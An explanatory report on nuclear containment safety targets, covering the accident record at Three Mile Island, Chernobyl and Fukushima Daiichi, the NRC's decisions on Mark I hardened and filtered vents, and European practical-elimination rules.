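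The lapsing test gives the same results as the plain one here, because the reactor with better pumps still has 0.52 large releases per million years. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would let that reactor pass and still fail Design B. However, any reactor with a CDF below the threshold could then do without a containment. The regulator would have to trust a calculated CDF of less than 1 in a million, and doubt about such claims was the original reason for a containment target.

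Dividing the LRF by the CDF target instead of the calculated CDF doesn't help either. With a target of 1 in 100,000, limiting this ratio to 0.1 is the same as limiting the LRF to 1 in a million, which the release guideline already does.

A more promising approach is to treat bypass separately. The regulator could cap its frequency and apply the CCFP test only to accidents that begin with the containment closed. In the two-sequence reactor, the containment then fails in 2 percent of cases both before and after the pumps improve, so improving them doesn't worsen the test result. A bypass cap of 0.5 per million years would allow all three versions, and a cap on CDF would still reject the one with the new accidents. Design B would fail whether its releases came from bypass or from a weak building.

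Taylor proposed something similar in 1990, pairing a test of the closed containment with a separate effort against bypass. But the regulator then needs another number for events too rare to count, and the ratio can still mislead within the remaining group if some of its accidents strain the containment much more than others.

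## How did containment perform in real core damage accidents?

Every version of the containment test uses calculated failure probabilities, and there are very few real accidents to compare them with. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 melted or destroyed five reactor cores. Four of the five were inside containments, and three of those containments lost their function.

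### Three Mile Island Unit 2

The accident in Pennsylvania began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the reactor's pressure and then stuck open. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that instruments wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water because a gauge on another tank suggested that the reactor had plenty of water. About half the core melted, according to an earlier NRC account.

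The overheated cladding reacted with steam and produced about 460 kg of hydrogen, which escaped into the containment and ignited 9 hours and 50 minutes after the accident began. Henrie and Postma (1987), in *Lessons Learned from Hydrogen Generation and Burning During the TMI-2 Event*, reconstructed the burn from pressure records and scorch marks. The flames crossed nearly the whole building in about 12 seconds, and the pressure peaked at about 200 kilopascals (kPa) above atmospheric. Steam from the stuck valve had earlier raised the pressure by less than 34 kPa. Engineers at first mistook the spike on the recorder chart for electrical noise, so the burn went essentially unnoticed for several days.

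The estimate depends on the pressure recorders because the temperature sensors were little help. According to *Data Integrity Review of Three Mile Island Unit 2 Hydrogen Burn Data*, the readings from all 16 sensors stayed below 93°C, although the recorded pressure implies an average gas temperature of about 650°C.

Henrie and Postma give the containment's design pressure as 450 kPa. *Investigation of the Behavior of TMI-2 Containment Structure for Hydrogen Burn Accidents*, by Kamil, Chen and colleagues, uses about 410 kPa, from the plant's safety report. The burn reached less than half of either figure. Kamil and colleagues estimated that, with heat also stressing the walls, the building would fail at about 1,070 kPa, more than five times the pressure of the burn. They also considered a worse accident, in which all the zirconium reacted and the hydrogen burned. The pressure would then have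 reached about 690 kPa, well above the design pressure but below their estimated failure pressure. The failure estimate was preliminary and left out local failures, for example around a hatch or a pipe, which could have opened a leak at a lower pressure.

Radioactive material left the plant, mostly through pipes meant to carry fluid out of the containment. Rogovin and Frampton (1980) traced the routes in *Three Mile Island*, the report of an inquiry for the NRC. Soon after the accident began, sump pumps started automatically and sent up to 8,100 gallons of spilled coolant to the auxiliary building next door. The operators switched the pumps off at 4:38 a.m., more than an hour before significant core damage, so this water carried little radioactivity.

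The letdown line, which continuously draws water from the reactor for purification, mattered more. The operators had to keep it open to cool the reactor safely, though they reduced the flow from 45 to about 20 gallons a minute. The purification and waste gas equipment at the other end had small leaks, which had released only a little radioactivity in normal operation. Once the coolant contained material from the damaged core, gas escaped through the same leaks into the auxiliary building and up the plant's stack. On 30 March the operators opened a vent on one tank and left it open, because pressure in the tank was using up their supply of borated water. Radiation above the stack briefly reached 1,200 milliroentgens per hour, a reading that apparently triggered the advice to evacuate that day.

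Rogovin and Frampton put the total release of iodine-131 by early May at about 14.6 curies, less than a millionth of what had been in the core. Far more xenon and other noble gases escaped, but the stack monitor went off scale on the first morning, so nobody measured them directly. The NRC estimates that the 2 million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, about 1 percent of the area's annual natural background dose.

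By the usual definitions the containment succeeded, although the letdown line was, strictly speaking, a small containment bypass that the operators had to keep open. The accident was also a milder test than it might have been, because the plant had electric power, the operators restored cooling, and the molten fuel stayed in the reactor vessel. Water sprays came on 32 seconds after the burn and quickly cooled the gas. The accident therefore shows that a large dry containment can withstand a hydrogen burn, but not how one would perform if the vessel failed during a blackout.

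### Chernobyl Unit 4

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine was an RBMK, a design that boils water in more than 1,600 pressure tubes through a stack of graphite. It had partial confinement. Strong compartments enclosed the pumps and the largest pipes, and steam from a break there would have flowed into pools of water and condensed. But the space above the reactor was an ordinary industrial hall, and the sealed cavity around the graphite could withstand the steam from only one burst tube, or a few at most.

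During a test on 26 April 1986, the reactor's power surged to many times its normal maximum within seconds. Fuel disintegrated, tubes burst, and steam threw the reactor's roughly 1,000-tonne cover plate upward. The rising plate tore the remaining tubes apart and left the core open to the air. The accident destroyed the core and its confinement almost simultaneously.

Graphite burned in the ruins at Chernobyl, and large releases continued for about ten days. In its 2008 report, the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) estimated that the accident released about 1,760 petabecquerels (PBq; 1 PBq is 1,000 terabecquerels) of iodine-131 and 85 PBq of cesium-137. These amounts were roughly half of the iodine-131 and a third of the cesium-137 in the core. The iodine-131 release was over three million times as large as Three Mile Island's, which was about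 0.0005 PBq.

The physicist Bernard Cohen wrote in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that, according to analyses made after the Chernobyl accident, a US-style containment would have kept in all the radioactivity. A building the size of the one at Three Mile Island, with 57,600 cubic meters of space, would have given the steam far more room to expand, but it would also have had to survive the impact of a flying plate, at least one violent explosion and a fire lasting days. No containment has been exposed to anything similar, so Cohen's conclusion seems too confident. The NRC reviewed the accident in 1989 and decided against immediate changes to its rules, citing differences between Soviet and US reactors that make such a power surge much less likely in the United States.

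Chernobyl had no containment, so it can't count as a test of one. But it illustrates a kind of accident that an average CCFP can hide, in which the event that destroys the core also breaks the building around it.

### Fukushima Daiichi Units 1 to 3

Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six boiling-water reactors. Units 1 to 3, which were running on 11 March 2011, had Mark I containments. At 2:46 p.m. an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami wrecked the seawater pumps that carried away the plant's heat, and it flooded the rooms that held most of the generators, switchboards and batteries. Units 1 and 2 lost even the battery power for their instruments, while Unit 3's batteries lasted for more than a day.

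Each unit had some cooling that did not need the generators. Unit 1 had a condenser that worked by natural circulation, but its valves had closed or nearly closed as the power failed. For hours the operators could not tell that it was barely working. Unit 3 had pumps driven by the reactor's own steam, which ran until early on 13 March. A similar pump in Unit 2 ran for nearly three days, but no one could control it.

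The table shows what happened after these systems stopped. The times for the start of core damage are calculated values that Siu and colleagues list. The other times come from the plant's records.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of core damage, hours after the earthquake | 4 | 77 | 42 |
| Highest recorded containment pressure, kPa above atmospheric | 740 | 650 | 540 |
| First successful venting, hours after the earthquake | 24 | none confirmed | 43 |
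| Hydrogen explosion in the reactor building, hours after the earthquake | 25 | none | 68 |

Pressure in Unit 1's containment reached about 1.7 times its design value of about 430 kPa. The other two containments also exceeded their design limit. Steam and hydrogen had much less room than at Three Mile Island because a Mark I containment has only about a tenth of the gas space.

Each unit had a hardened vent, but unlike the ABWR's, it required operators to open valves before gas could reach the rupture disk. Those valves needed electricity and compressed air. At Unit 1, the plant's manager ordered preparations for venting shortly after midnight on 12 March. Operators waited for confirmation that people nearby had left, then entered the dark reactor building that morning. One team opened the first valve by hand, but a second team turned back because the radiation was too high. Workers later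 opened another valve with a portable compressor, and the pressure fell at about 2:30 p.m., some 14 hours after the order.

The operators vented Unit 3 on the morning of 13 March. They had also set the valves for venting at Unit 2, but the explosion at Unit 3 on 14 March closed one of them, and later attempts to vent produced no clear fall in pressure. The pressure then collapsed on the morning of 15 March, which means the containment had developed a large leak. Much of the contamination northwest of the plant dates from that day.

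The containments were full of nitrogen, so hydrogen could not burn inside them as it had at Three Mile Island. The hydrogen leaked out, probably mostly past the seals of the drywell head, and collected in the upper floors of the reactor buildings. The buildings of Units 1 and 3 exploded, but Unit 2's did not, probably because the explosion at Unit 1 had knocked out a wall panel and let the hydrogen escape. Unit 4's reactor had no fuel in it, but its building exploded on 15 March because hydrogen from Unit 3 had flowed into it through shared vent pipes.

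None of the three containments would clearly have met the NRC's 24-hour goal for new reactors. Unit 1 began releasing radioactive material about 11 hours after core damage began. Siu and colleagues give longer intervals, 32 hours for Unit 2 and 24 hours for Unit 3, but these are hard to reconcile with the plant's records. Unit 2's containment pressure had collapsed within about 16 hours of the start of core damage. Operators vented Unit 3's containment at about the time core damage began there, and leaked hydrogen wrecked the building 26 hours later.

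UNSCEAR puts the total release to the air at about 100 to 500 PBq of iodine-131 and 6 to 20 PBq of cesium-137. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident gives 100 to 400 PBq and 7 to 20 PBq. UNSCEAR's 2020/2021 report used values near the low end for its dose calculations, about 120 PBq of iodine-131 and 10 PBq of cesium-137. Even at the top of these ranges, the three damaged reactors together released less than a third as much iodine-131 as Chernobyl and less than a quarter as much cesium-137.

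UNSCEAR estimates that about 1 to 3 percent of the cesium-137 in the three Fukushima Daiichi cores escaped, compared with about a third at Chernobyl. Water and surfaces inside the Fukushima plants trapped much of the rest. All three containments would still count as failures in a CCFP calculation.

### How one flood disabled both layers

The flood disabled the generators and seawater pumps, which the plant needed both to prevent core damage and to protect the containment. Without the pumps, the operators couldn't remove heat from the containment, and without electricity they had no sprays to lower its pressure and couldn't easily open the vents. They had also lost many of the instruments they needed to judge how urgent the problem was.

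Each failure then made others more likely. Radiation from Unit 1's damaged core kept workers away from its vent valves. The explosion at Unit 1 damaged the hoses they were preparing for seawater and a cable they had just laid to power Unit 2. The explosion at Unit 3 damaged hoses again. A PRA that models one reactor at a time leaves out these effects because it assumes the neighboring units are not also having an accident.

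Units 5 and 6 had been shut down for inspection and had less heat to remove. They also had a working generator, which survived because it stood on higher ground than the others and was air-cooled, so it didn't need the wrecked seawater pumps. An extra generator of the usual kind in the same basement as the others would have flooded too. The two units shared the surviving generator's power and avoided core damage.

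### Three failures out of four

Three of the four containments failed. That is a rate of 0.75, more than seven times the NRC's guideline for CCFP, but it may not be the real CCFP.

Estimating a general containment failure probability from Three Mile Island and the three Fukushima units treats the Fukushima units as separate trials, although one flood caused all three failures. It also applies a result that comes mostly from Mark I containments to every type, including large dry ones like the one that held at Three Mile Island. Four cases would be too few for a reliable estimate even if they were independent.

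The first problem greatly changes the strength of the evidence. If the four cases were independent, the record would be about 70 times as likely with a CCFP of 0.5 as with one of 0.1, which would be strong evidence against the guideline value. If the flood counts as a single trial, the record is one success and one failure, which is less than three times as likely with a CCFP of 0.5 as with 0.1. Counting the flood once probably goes slightly too far, since the units lost cooling at different times and their operators had separate chances to save them, but the flood is much closer to one trial than to three.

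Analysts have the same difficulty in estimating how often cores are damaged. Siu and colleagues describe Cochran's 2011 estimate of about 2 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for plants with Mark I or Mark II containments. Cochran counted the Fukushima units as three events in 1,900 reactor-years. Counting them as one would give about 0.5 per 1,000. Kaiser (2012), who estimated the rate for all power reactors, counted Fukushima as one event.

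Analysts also disagree about which accidents to count. Cochran's 2011 estimate for all power reactors used 11 events, including partial melting at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France. Other estimates used between three and six. Counting Fermi 1 as core damage would change the containment tally to three failures out of five, since its containment released nothing significant.

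The failure rate depends even more on how failure is defined. Siu and colleagues consider Chernobyl the only large early release so far, so if only such releases count, none of the four containments failed. If any unplanned release counts, all four failed, including Three Mile Island's. The same four accidents can therefore give a failure rate of 0, 75 or 100 percent.

Siu and colleagues' main objection to using accident statistics in regulation is that they treat reactors as "exchangeable", meaning that an accident at any one of them would be equally informative about all the others. But the calculated CDFs of US plants vary by more than a factor of ten, and owners have changed their plants a great deal since 1979, partly because of these accidents. Limiting the data to US light-water reactors doesn't help much, because with one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, the plausible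 CDF still ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000 per year. CCFP is even harder to estimate, because only accidents that damage a core provide data.

They also warn about drawing lessons from one event. Fukushima Daini, a few miles down the coast from Daiichi, had four reactors with Mark II containments. Its staff saved all four with the help of one surviving power line. If the tsunami had been as high at Daini as it was at Daiichi, and much lower at Daiichi, people might now be discussing the weaknesses of a different plant and a different containment.

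Apostolakis, who started the project behind Siu and colleagues' guide while he was an NRC commissioner, concluded that global statistics were of little value for regulatory decisions. Wheatley, of ETH Zurich, gives experience more weight. He argues that PRA has flaws when used to estimate a plant's overall risk, and that analysts should complement it with statistics. His own estimate, based on precursors (incidents that could have led to core damage but didn't), suggests that CDF has fallen substantially since Three Mile Island, to about the level estimated in PRAs.

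Precursors are much more common than accidents, so Wheatley's method greatly reduces the small-sample problem. It can't do this for CCFP, because an incident that stops short of core damage shows how close the core came to harm but hardly anything about how well the containment would have withstood molten fuel, hydrogen and a failed vessel. For containments, analysts depend mainly on experiments, models and these few accidents.

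### What the record counts against

The accidents do make some claims harder to believe, such as the claim that the average containment would fail in only 1 in 100 core damage accidents of all kinds. If the flood is counted once, the record is one success and one failure, which is about nine times as likely with a CCFP of 0.1 as with 0.01. This is still weak evidence, and it may not apply to a modern large dry containment, which is not an average one.

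The record is also strong evidence against treating containment failures at neighboring units as independent. If the three containments at Fukushima had each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing after core damage, all three would have failed in only 1 in 1,000 such accidents. An analyst who correctly estimated each containment's failure probability in ordinary accidents could still have badly underestimated the chance that all three would fail together.

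The Fukushima Daiichi accident casts the most doubt on PRAs that leave out external hazards. In a study limited to faults inside the plant, a Mark I containment might seem adequate, because in many of those accidents the operators would have the power, water and working vents that the flood took away at Fukushima.

The Fukushima failures contradict a fleet-wide containment failure probability of one in ten much more than they contradict the calculations for this kind of accident. In 2004, the Brookhaven guide for the NRC had already assigned a Mark I containment an early failure probability of 1 if the core melted through the vessel onto a dry floor. US regulators had known about the design's weakness for decades.

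## What was done about reactors whose containments were known to be weak?

The main weakness of the Mark I, a containment General Electric designed for boiling-water reactors, is its small volume. In 1992, 24 reactors in the United States had Mark I containments. By the NRC's comparisons, a Mark I has roughly a seventh of the volume of a large dry containment, although its design pressure is, if anything, slightly higher.

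The containment can be this small because it condenses steam instead of storing it. The reactor stands in a steel-walled drywell, which large pipes connect to a ring-shaped wetwell about half full of water. If a reactor pipe breaks, the steam rushes into the water and condenses, which keeps the pressure down. A large dry containment has no such pool and instead gives the steam room to expand.

Beckner, Mitchell and colleagues explained in *The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Containment Performance Improvement Program* why the pool may not protect the containment after core damage. Water can't condense hydrogen or the gases released when molten fuel eats into concrete, so these gases build up in the small containment. Molten fuel may also spread across the drywell floor and melt through the steel shell.

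### A high failure probability and a low accident frequency

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 used Peach Bottom, a Mark I plant, as its example of a boiling-water reactor. Critics often cite the study for a containment failure probability of 90 percent, but that figure comes from a trade newsletter's account of a talk to utility executives in 1986. According to the newsletter, Harold Denton, then a senior NRC official, said the study implied a probability of about 90 percent. Beckner and colleagues summarized the study's finding without giving a number, writing that the core was relatively unlikely to melt but that a large melt could severely challenge the containment.

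The NRC's 1990 study of five plants put the conditional containment failure probability for Peach Bottom at about 0.75, according to *Evaluation of Options*, a 2012 NRC staff analysis. That is far above the 0.1 that the commissioners accepted for new designs, also in 1990.

The NRC let the plants keep running, partly because it thought their cores were unlikely to melt. Boiling-water reactors have many systems that can add water to the core, and drafts of the 1990 study estimated Peach Bottom's core melt frequency at about 1 in a million per year. With a CCFP of 0.75, its containment would fail slightly less than once in a million years. These estimates put Peach Bottom close to the hypothetical Design B and within even the old guideline for large releases.

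This reasoning worked less well for other Mark I plants, whose estimated core damage frequencies went as high as 1 in 10,000 per year. At that frequency, a CCFP of 0.75 means 75 containment failures in a million years.

Peach Bottom's low estimate also depended on its containment. In the most frequent type of accident in the 1975 study, the plant loses the systems that remove heat from the pool. The core stays covered at first, but over 20 to 30 hours the pool heats up and the rising pressure breaks the containment. The break can damage the pumps that supply water to the core. Even before the break, high pressure in the containment can force shut the valves that keep pressure in the reactor low enough for those pumps to work. The core then overheats, and the containment may already be broken by that time.

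The later study's analysts assumed that operators would vent the containment in time, which greatly lowered the estimated frequency of this accident. Beckner and colleagues indicated that the core melt frequency would have been about 1 in 100,000 without that assumption. So the low frequency that was supposed to make up for a weak containment depended on the operators' ability to vent that containment safely.

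### Six possible improvements

In December 1987 the NRC's staff began what became the Containment Performance Improvement program, starting with the Mark I containment. They looked for ways to prevent core damage as well as to protect the containment, and considered six kinds of improvement.

| Improvement | What it would do | Staff's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen control | Keep the containment full of nitrogen around shutdowns and startups, and store spare nitrogen on site | Little effect on risk |
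| Alternate water supply | Pump water into the reactor or onto the drywell floor without normal or emergency AC power | Recommended |
| Hardened vent | Release gas through a strong pipe | Recommended |
| More reliable depressurization | Provide extra power for the valves that lower the reactor's pressure, so that low-pressure pumps can cool the core | Recommended |
| Core debris controls | Build curbs to keep molten fuel away from the steel shell | Not recommended, since they might not work and could be expensive |
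| Procedures and training | Adopt better emergency instructions | Strongly encouraged, but voluntary |

At a workshop in Baltimore in February 1988, specialists disagreed about whether molten fuel would get through the shell and whether water would stop it. But they agreed that water on top of the fuel would trap some of the radioactive material even if the shell failed. That was one reason the staff preferred a water supply to curbs.

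The staff compared the improvements by the radiation dose they would avert for each million dollars spent. They measured this in person-rem, the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. The NRC valued a person-rem at $1,000 at the time, so an improvement had to avert about 1,000 person-rem per million dollars to pay for itself. The staff combined each one with faster enforcement of the agency's new station blackout rule, which required plants to cope with a total loss of AC power:

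- the blackout rule alone averted 990 person-rem per million dollars;
- with a hardened vent, 4,060 to 9,630;
- with better depressurization, 72 to 290;
- with an alternate water supply, 62 to 190;
- with all three, 1,810 to 14,400.

The vent was easily worth its cost, but the water supply and the depressurization system were worth theirs only as part of the full package. In January 1989 the staff asked the commissioners to order the package. The commissioners instead told the staff to speed up the blackout rule and to approve hardened vents for owners who volunteered to install them. For owners who didn't, the staff would do a separate analysis under the backfit rule. Owners only had to consider the other two improvements as part of a wider study of their plants.

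The program therefore did the most to promote the improvement whose main benefit was preventing core damage. Supplying water to the drywell floor remained optional, although the Brookhaven guide's figures suggest that it can greatly improve the chance that a Mark I containment survives once the core has melted.

For the other containment types, the NRC found no improvement worth imposing on every plant and asked owners to examine their own designs. The Mark II has a larger volume than the Mark I, which gives operators more time before they need to vent. But molten fuel might break pipes or drains in its drywell floor, and vented gas could then bypass the suppression pool. In a Mark III, venting could release more radioactive material than keeping the containment closed. It relies on igniters to burn off hydrogen, but they don't work in a blackout, so hydrogen could build up and explode when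 the power returned.

### How a hardened vent works

Boiling-water reactors already had vents, and their emergency procedures included venting. But the vent path at many Mark I plants included sheet-metal ductwork that could withstand only a few pounds per square inch. High pressure would have burst the duct and filled the reactor building with steam, possibly damaging equipment and keeping workers out.

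In September 1989 the NRC told owners in Generic Letter 89-16 that it would approve hardened vents if they proposed them. A hardened vent has a strong pipe in place of the ductwork, and operators would use it to release some gas before the pressure could break the containment. The staff thought the valves should be operable from the control room and have power independent of the plant's AC supply.

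The effect of venting depends on whether the core is still intact. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Containment Venting is Cool(ing)* describes how operators can keep the core from melting by pumping water into the reactor and releasing the steam into the pool. This heats the pool, and operators eventually have to vent it to remove the heat. Because the core is intact, the vented steam contains only the small amount of radioactivity normally found in the coolant, and it has already passed through the pool.

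A vent improves both prevention and mitigation in these accidents. Without one, the containment often fails before the core is damaged, so making such accidents rarer lowers the CCFP as well as the CDF. The better pumps in the earlier example, by contrast, raised the CCFP.

After core damage, venting can release a large amount of radioactive material, even though the pool traps some of it. By venting, operators accept a definite release to avoid a bigger one and to keep the containment under control. Venting helps much less if molten fuel has already gone through the containment shell, because radioactive material then has another way out.

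### What the NRC ordered after Fukushima

In March 2012, the NRC ordered the owners of all Mark I and Mark II reactors to install reliable hardened vents because operators at Fukushima had struggled with venting (NRC, 2012). The order, EA-12-050, applied to 31 reactors at 20 sites.

The commissioners considered these vents necessary for adequate protection of the public, and in such cases the NRC may not take cost into account. But the vents were meant mainly to help operators prevent core damage, and they were not required to work in the heat, hydrogen and radiation that follow it. The NRC acknowledged that this did not settle how to protect the containment and limit the release if operators had to vent after the core had melted.

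In November 2012 the staff offered the commissioners four options in SECY-12-0157:

1. Require nothing beyond the March order.
2. Require vents that would still work after core damage, at about $2 million per reactor.
3. Require such vents with an external filter, at about $15 million per reactor.
4. Develop a standard for limiting releases and let each owner choose how to meet it, for example with the pool, sprays or a filter.

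They recommended the filter. Vented gas typically passes through a tank of water or a bed of solid material, which traps most of the particles and much of the iodine. Several companies already sold such systems.

### What a filter is worth

To estimate the benefit, the staff assumed a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year and used computer models of a long power failure at a Mark I plant. Osborn, Bixler and colleagues (2012) extended the models to off-site effects in *MACCS2 Consequence Analysis for BWR Mark I and Mark II Filtered Containment*. The calculated public dose within 50 miles averaged 10.2 person-rem per reactor-year with the March 2012 vents alone, 5.9 with a vent built for severe accidents, and 2.0 with a filter.

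The staff converted the dose savings into dollars at $2,000 per person-rem. They assumed that each reactor would run for another 25 years, and discounted later benefits at 3 percent a year:

benefit = dose avoided per year × $2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03

The last factor is about 17.6, so avoiding 8.2 person-rem per year with a filter was worth about $290,000. They calculated the other benefits in a similar way.

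| Millions of dollars per reactor | Severe accident vent | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Workers' health | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Property off site | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Property on site | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Total benefit | 0.78 | 1.34 |
| Total cost, including operation and NRC work | 2.03 | 16.13 |

Neither option's benefits covered its cost. The filter cost about 12 times its benefit, so the core damage frequency would have had to reach about 1 in 4,000 per year to justify it. The filter provided $0.56 million more in benefit than the severe accident vent but cost $14.1 million more, which would have been justified only if the frequency reached about 1 in 2,000 per year.

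That is close to the rate for Mark I and II plants if Fukushima counts as a single event, though one event is weak evidence.

The calculation is also sensitive to how much radioactive material the pool would trap. In one of the staff's main cases, the containment failed from overpressure, and the release contaminated 72 square kilometers and caused $850 million in off-site damage. In a much more pessimistic case, with little trapping by the pool or sprays, the economic cost was $33 billion. In that case, a filter would save $11.6 million in off-site damage and $2.8 million in public health costs per reactor. The smaller benefits in the table bring the total to about $14.8 million, not far short of the filter's cost, even at the original accident frequency.

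The uncertainty about the filter's price, however, weakened the case for it. The NRC's staff noted that some stakeholders expected the price to be two or three times higher.

The analysis left out accidents involving several reactors at one site, although one had just happened at Fukushima. Its main estimate also didn't count the benefit of avoiding a shutdown of other reactors around the country, like the one in Japan. Including these would have made the filter look better, but the staff didn't claim to know by how much.

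### The case for filters, and against them

The staff conceded that the quantified benefits did not justify a filter. They argued that it was still worth having because a Mark I containment was more likely than not to fail after core damage, and a filter would make up for some of that weakness. It would also give the containment some independence from the core cooling systems. In a crisis, operators might hesitate less to vent if they knew that most of the radioactive material would stay behind.

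The NRC's method for screening proposed safety improvements was of little use here because it relied on the expected reduction in CDF, which is zero for a filter that only works after core damage. The NRC acknowledged this limitation in its guidelines and left such proposals to case-by-case judgment because, it said, there were very few of them. It had considered making a balance between prevention and mitigation part of its approach to defense in depth, but had never formally adopted such a balance or criteria for it. The one-in-ten guideline applied to new designs, so the staff could not cite it as a standard that existing plants had failed to meet.

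They also pointed out that most countries with Mark I or II reactors had installed filtered vents or planned to. Pilgrim Watch, a group concerned with the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, noted that Sweden and Switzerland already used filters and that Slovenia and Japan were about to install them. Sweden had equipped all its reactors by the end of the 1980s, in response to Three Mile Island. Japan's new regulator included filtered venting in its 2013 rules for boiling-water reactors. Many of these countries' regulators treated severe accidents as a separate level of defense in depth, and one of their aims was to avoid having to move people from their homes.

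Kearney (2012), in *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents*, reported that the industry and the ACRS preferred the fourth option, a performance standard. The NRC staff thought it would work but take too long. The Nuclear Energy Institute itself expected at least two years of meetings before owners could begin the detailed engineering.

There was a reasonable technical argument for waiting. A filter cleans only the gas that goes through it. If the drywell floor is dry and molten fuel breaches the shell, much of the radioactive material bypasses the filter, so owners would need a way to flood the floor in any case. The staff accepted that every option depended on flooding the floor, but assumed that portable pumps the NRC already required could do it. An owner who could reliably flood the floor and vent through the pool might get most of the benefit of a filter for much less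 money. But it was harder to establish whether the pool would trap enough radioactive material, and a filter depended less on how the accident unfolded.

In March 2013 a majority of the commissioners rejected the filter order. They chose severe accident vents and told their staff to use a rulemaking to study filters and other ways of limiting releases. Power Magazine reported that many people saw the decision as a victory for the industry. Paul Gunter of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear said in the group's *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation for filtered vent on unreliable* (2013) that filters would "at least provide a significant additional layer" of defense in depth.

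In June 2013, the NRC issued a new order, EA-13-109, which required wetwell vents to keep working after core damage (NRC, 2013). For the drywell, where vented gas would bypass the pool, owners could either install another severe accident vent or show that they were unlikely to need one. The main way to show this was with a plan for adding water to cool the molten fuel, so the binding order included the 1989 idea of an alternate water supply.

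### When the risk is already below the goal

The rulemaking was the last chance to require filters. The NRC staff considered six possible standards, including a limit on total public dose, a limit on CCFP that the industry had suggested, and a standard that would practically eliminate long-term relocation. But the staff first had to show that any new requirement would substantially improve safety, and for this they again used the NRC's health objectives.

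Aaron Szabo, who managed the project, explained the staff's estimate to an ACRS subcommittee in November 2014. According to the transcript, the NRC's *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2014), the staff combined the worst figures from different plants. They took the highest estimated frequency of a long power failure at any Mark I or II plant, about 7 in a million per year, and the calculated release with the highest cancer risk. They assumed that portable equipment bought after Fukushima would prevent core damage 60 percent of the time, and that if it didn't, no later action would help.

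The result was a cancer death risk of 7 in 100 million per year for an average person within ten miles. The health objective is 1.8 in a million, about 25 times higher. (Szabo said they had multiplied by 0.6 to account for the portable equipment. A 60 percent success rate implies 0.4, which would make the risk lower still.)

The staff's more detailed calculations assumed that operators would fail at important tasks with probabilities of 0.1 or 0.3. John Stetkar, who chaired the meeting, said there was "no basis whatsoever" for those numbers. But he found the simpler worst-case estimate very compelling because it didn't rely on operators doing anything correctly after core damage.

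No containment improvement could pass this test, because even a perfect one could remove only the remaining risk of 7 in 100 million, which the staff did not consider substantial. The same would be true of any reactor with a low enough core damage frequency, including Design B. The portable pumps and generators made a filter even harder to justify, because when they prevent core damage, there is no release for the filter to capture.

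If the estimate was right, this result was sensible. Filters for all 31 reactors would have cost about $500 million, and the NRC could probably have asked for something more useful. But the estimate depends on knowing how often long power failures will occur and on almost everyone near the plant evacuating. The health objectives also leave out contaminated land and lost homes, which were among the main harms at Fukushima. So supporters of filters had to appeal to defense in depth, or ask the NRC to protect people from harms other than deaths from radiation.

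Szabo thought that such a new standard would affect far more than the Mark I and II plants, and that the commissioners should decide on it first. They had recently confirmed the importance of the health objectives when they agreed, in a separate case, not to require owners to move spent fuel out of storage pools sooner. The staff had estimated the worst-case risk in that case at 1 in 100 million per year.

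The staff submitted the matter to the commissioners in SECY-15-0085 in June 2015. That August the commissioners ended the rulemaking and left order EA-13-109 in place. Owners of Mark I and II reactors have to be able to vent the containment after core damage, but they don't have to filter the release or keep their CCFP below any particular value.

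## What do European and international rules require in place of a ratio?

European rules for new reactors require the designer to show that any core melt that would cause an early or large release is physically impossible or extremely unlikely. Regulators call this practical elimination. The plant has to contain every other core melt well enough that people nearby need only limited protection. The rules set no ratio between core damage and containment failure. Under them, a low calculated risk would not have ended the discussion of filters as it did in the United States.

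The term "practical elimination" dates from 1993, when French and German authorities were setting objectives for the next generation of pressurized-water reactors. IRSN's *The “practical elimination” approach of accident situations for water-cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020), a paper by the French regulator's technical advisers, explains that research since Three Mile Island had made it seem feasible to design a plant that could contain most core melts. But a few accidents might break the containment so suddenly and violently that nobody knew how to limit the release. The authorities wanted to eliminate these accidents. Since a designer can strictly prove elimination only for something physically impossible, they added the word "practically".

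In 1999, a group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still used a ratio for existing reactors. It set a target CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year and said that mitigation could make large releases needing a prompt response at least ten times less likely, which is close to a CCFP of 0.1. For future plants, the group lowered the CDF target to 1 in 100,000 per year and replaced the factor of ten with practical elimination of large early releases.

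### Three sets of rules

The IAEA published its design requirements, SSR-2/1, in 2012 and revised them in 2016 after Fukushima. IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a 2024 guide to applying them, quotes the main provisions. Designers must practically eliminate conditions that could lead to an early or large release. For the remaining core melts, protective measures limited in duration and area must be enough, and there must be time to take them. IAEA standards are not binding on most national programs, but many countries use them in their own regulations.

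The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) adopted nearly the same objective for new reactors in 2010. WENRA's *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013) defines an early release as one that requires off-site emergency measures but leaves too little time to carry them out. It defines a large release as one that requires measures that cannot be limited in area or time, such as permanently relocating people. Neither definition specifies a quantity of radioactive material.

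The aim is also part of binding European Union law. Under the 2014 amendment of the Euratom safety directive, member states must require that new nuclear installations have "the objective of preventing accidents" and of avoiding early and large releases if an accident happens. WENRA says these requirements came from its own objective for core melts. They also serve as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements at existing plants. The directive's article on releases does not prescribe practical elimination as the method, so countries can comply in different ways.

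### Impossible, or extremely unlikely

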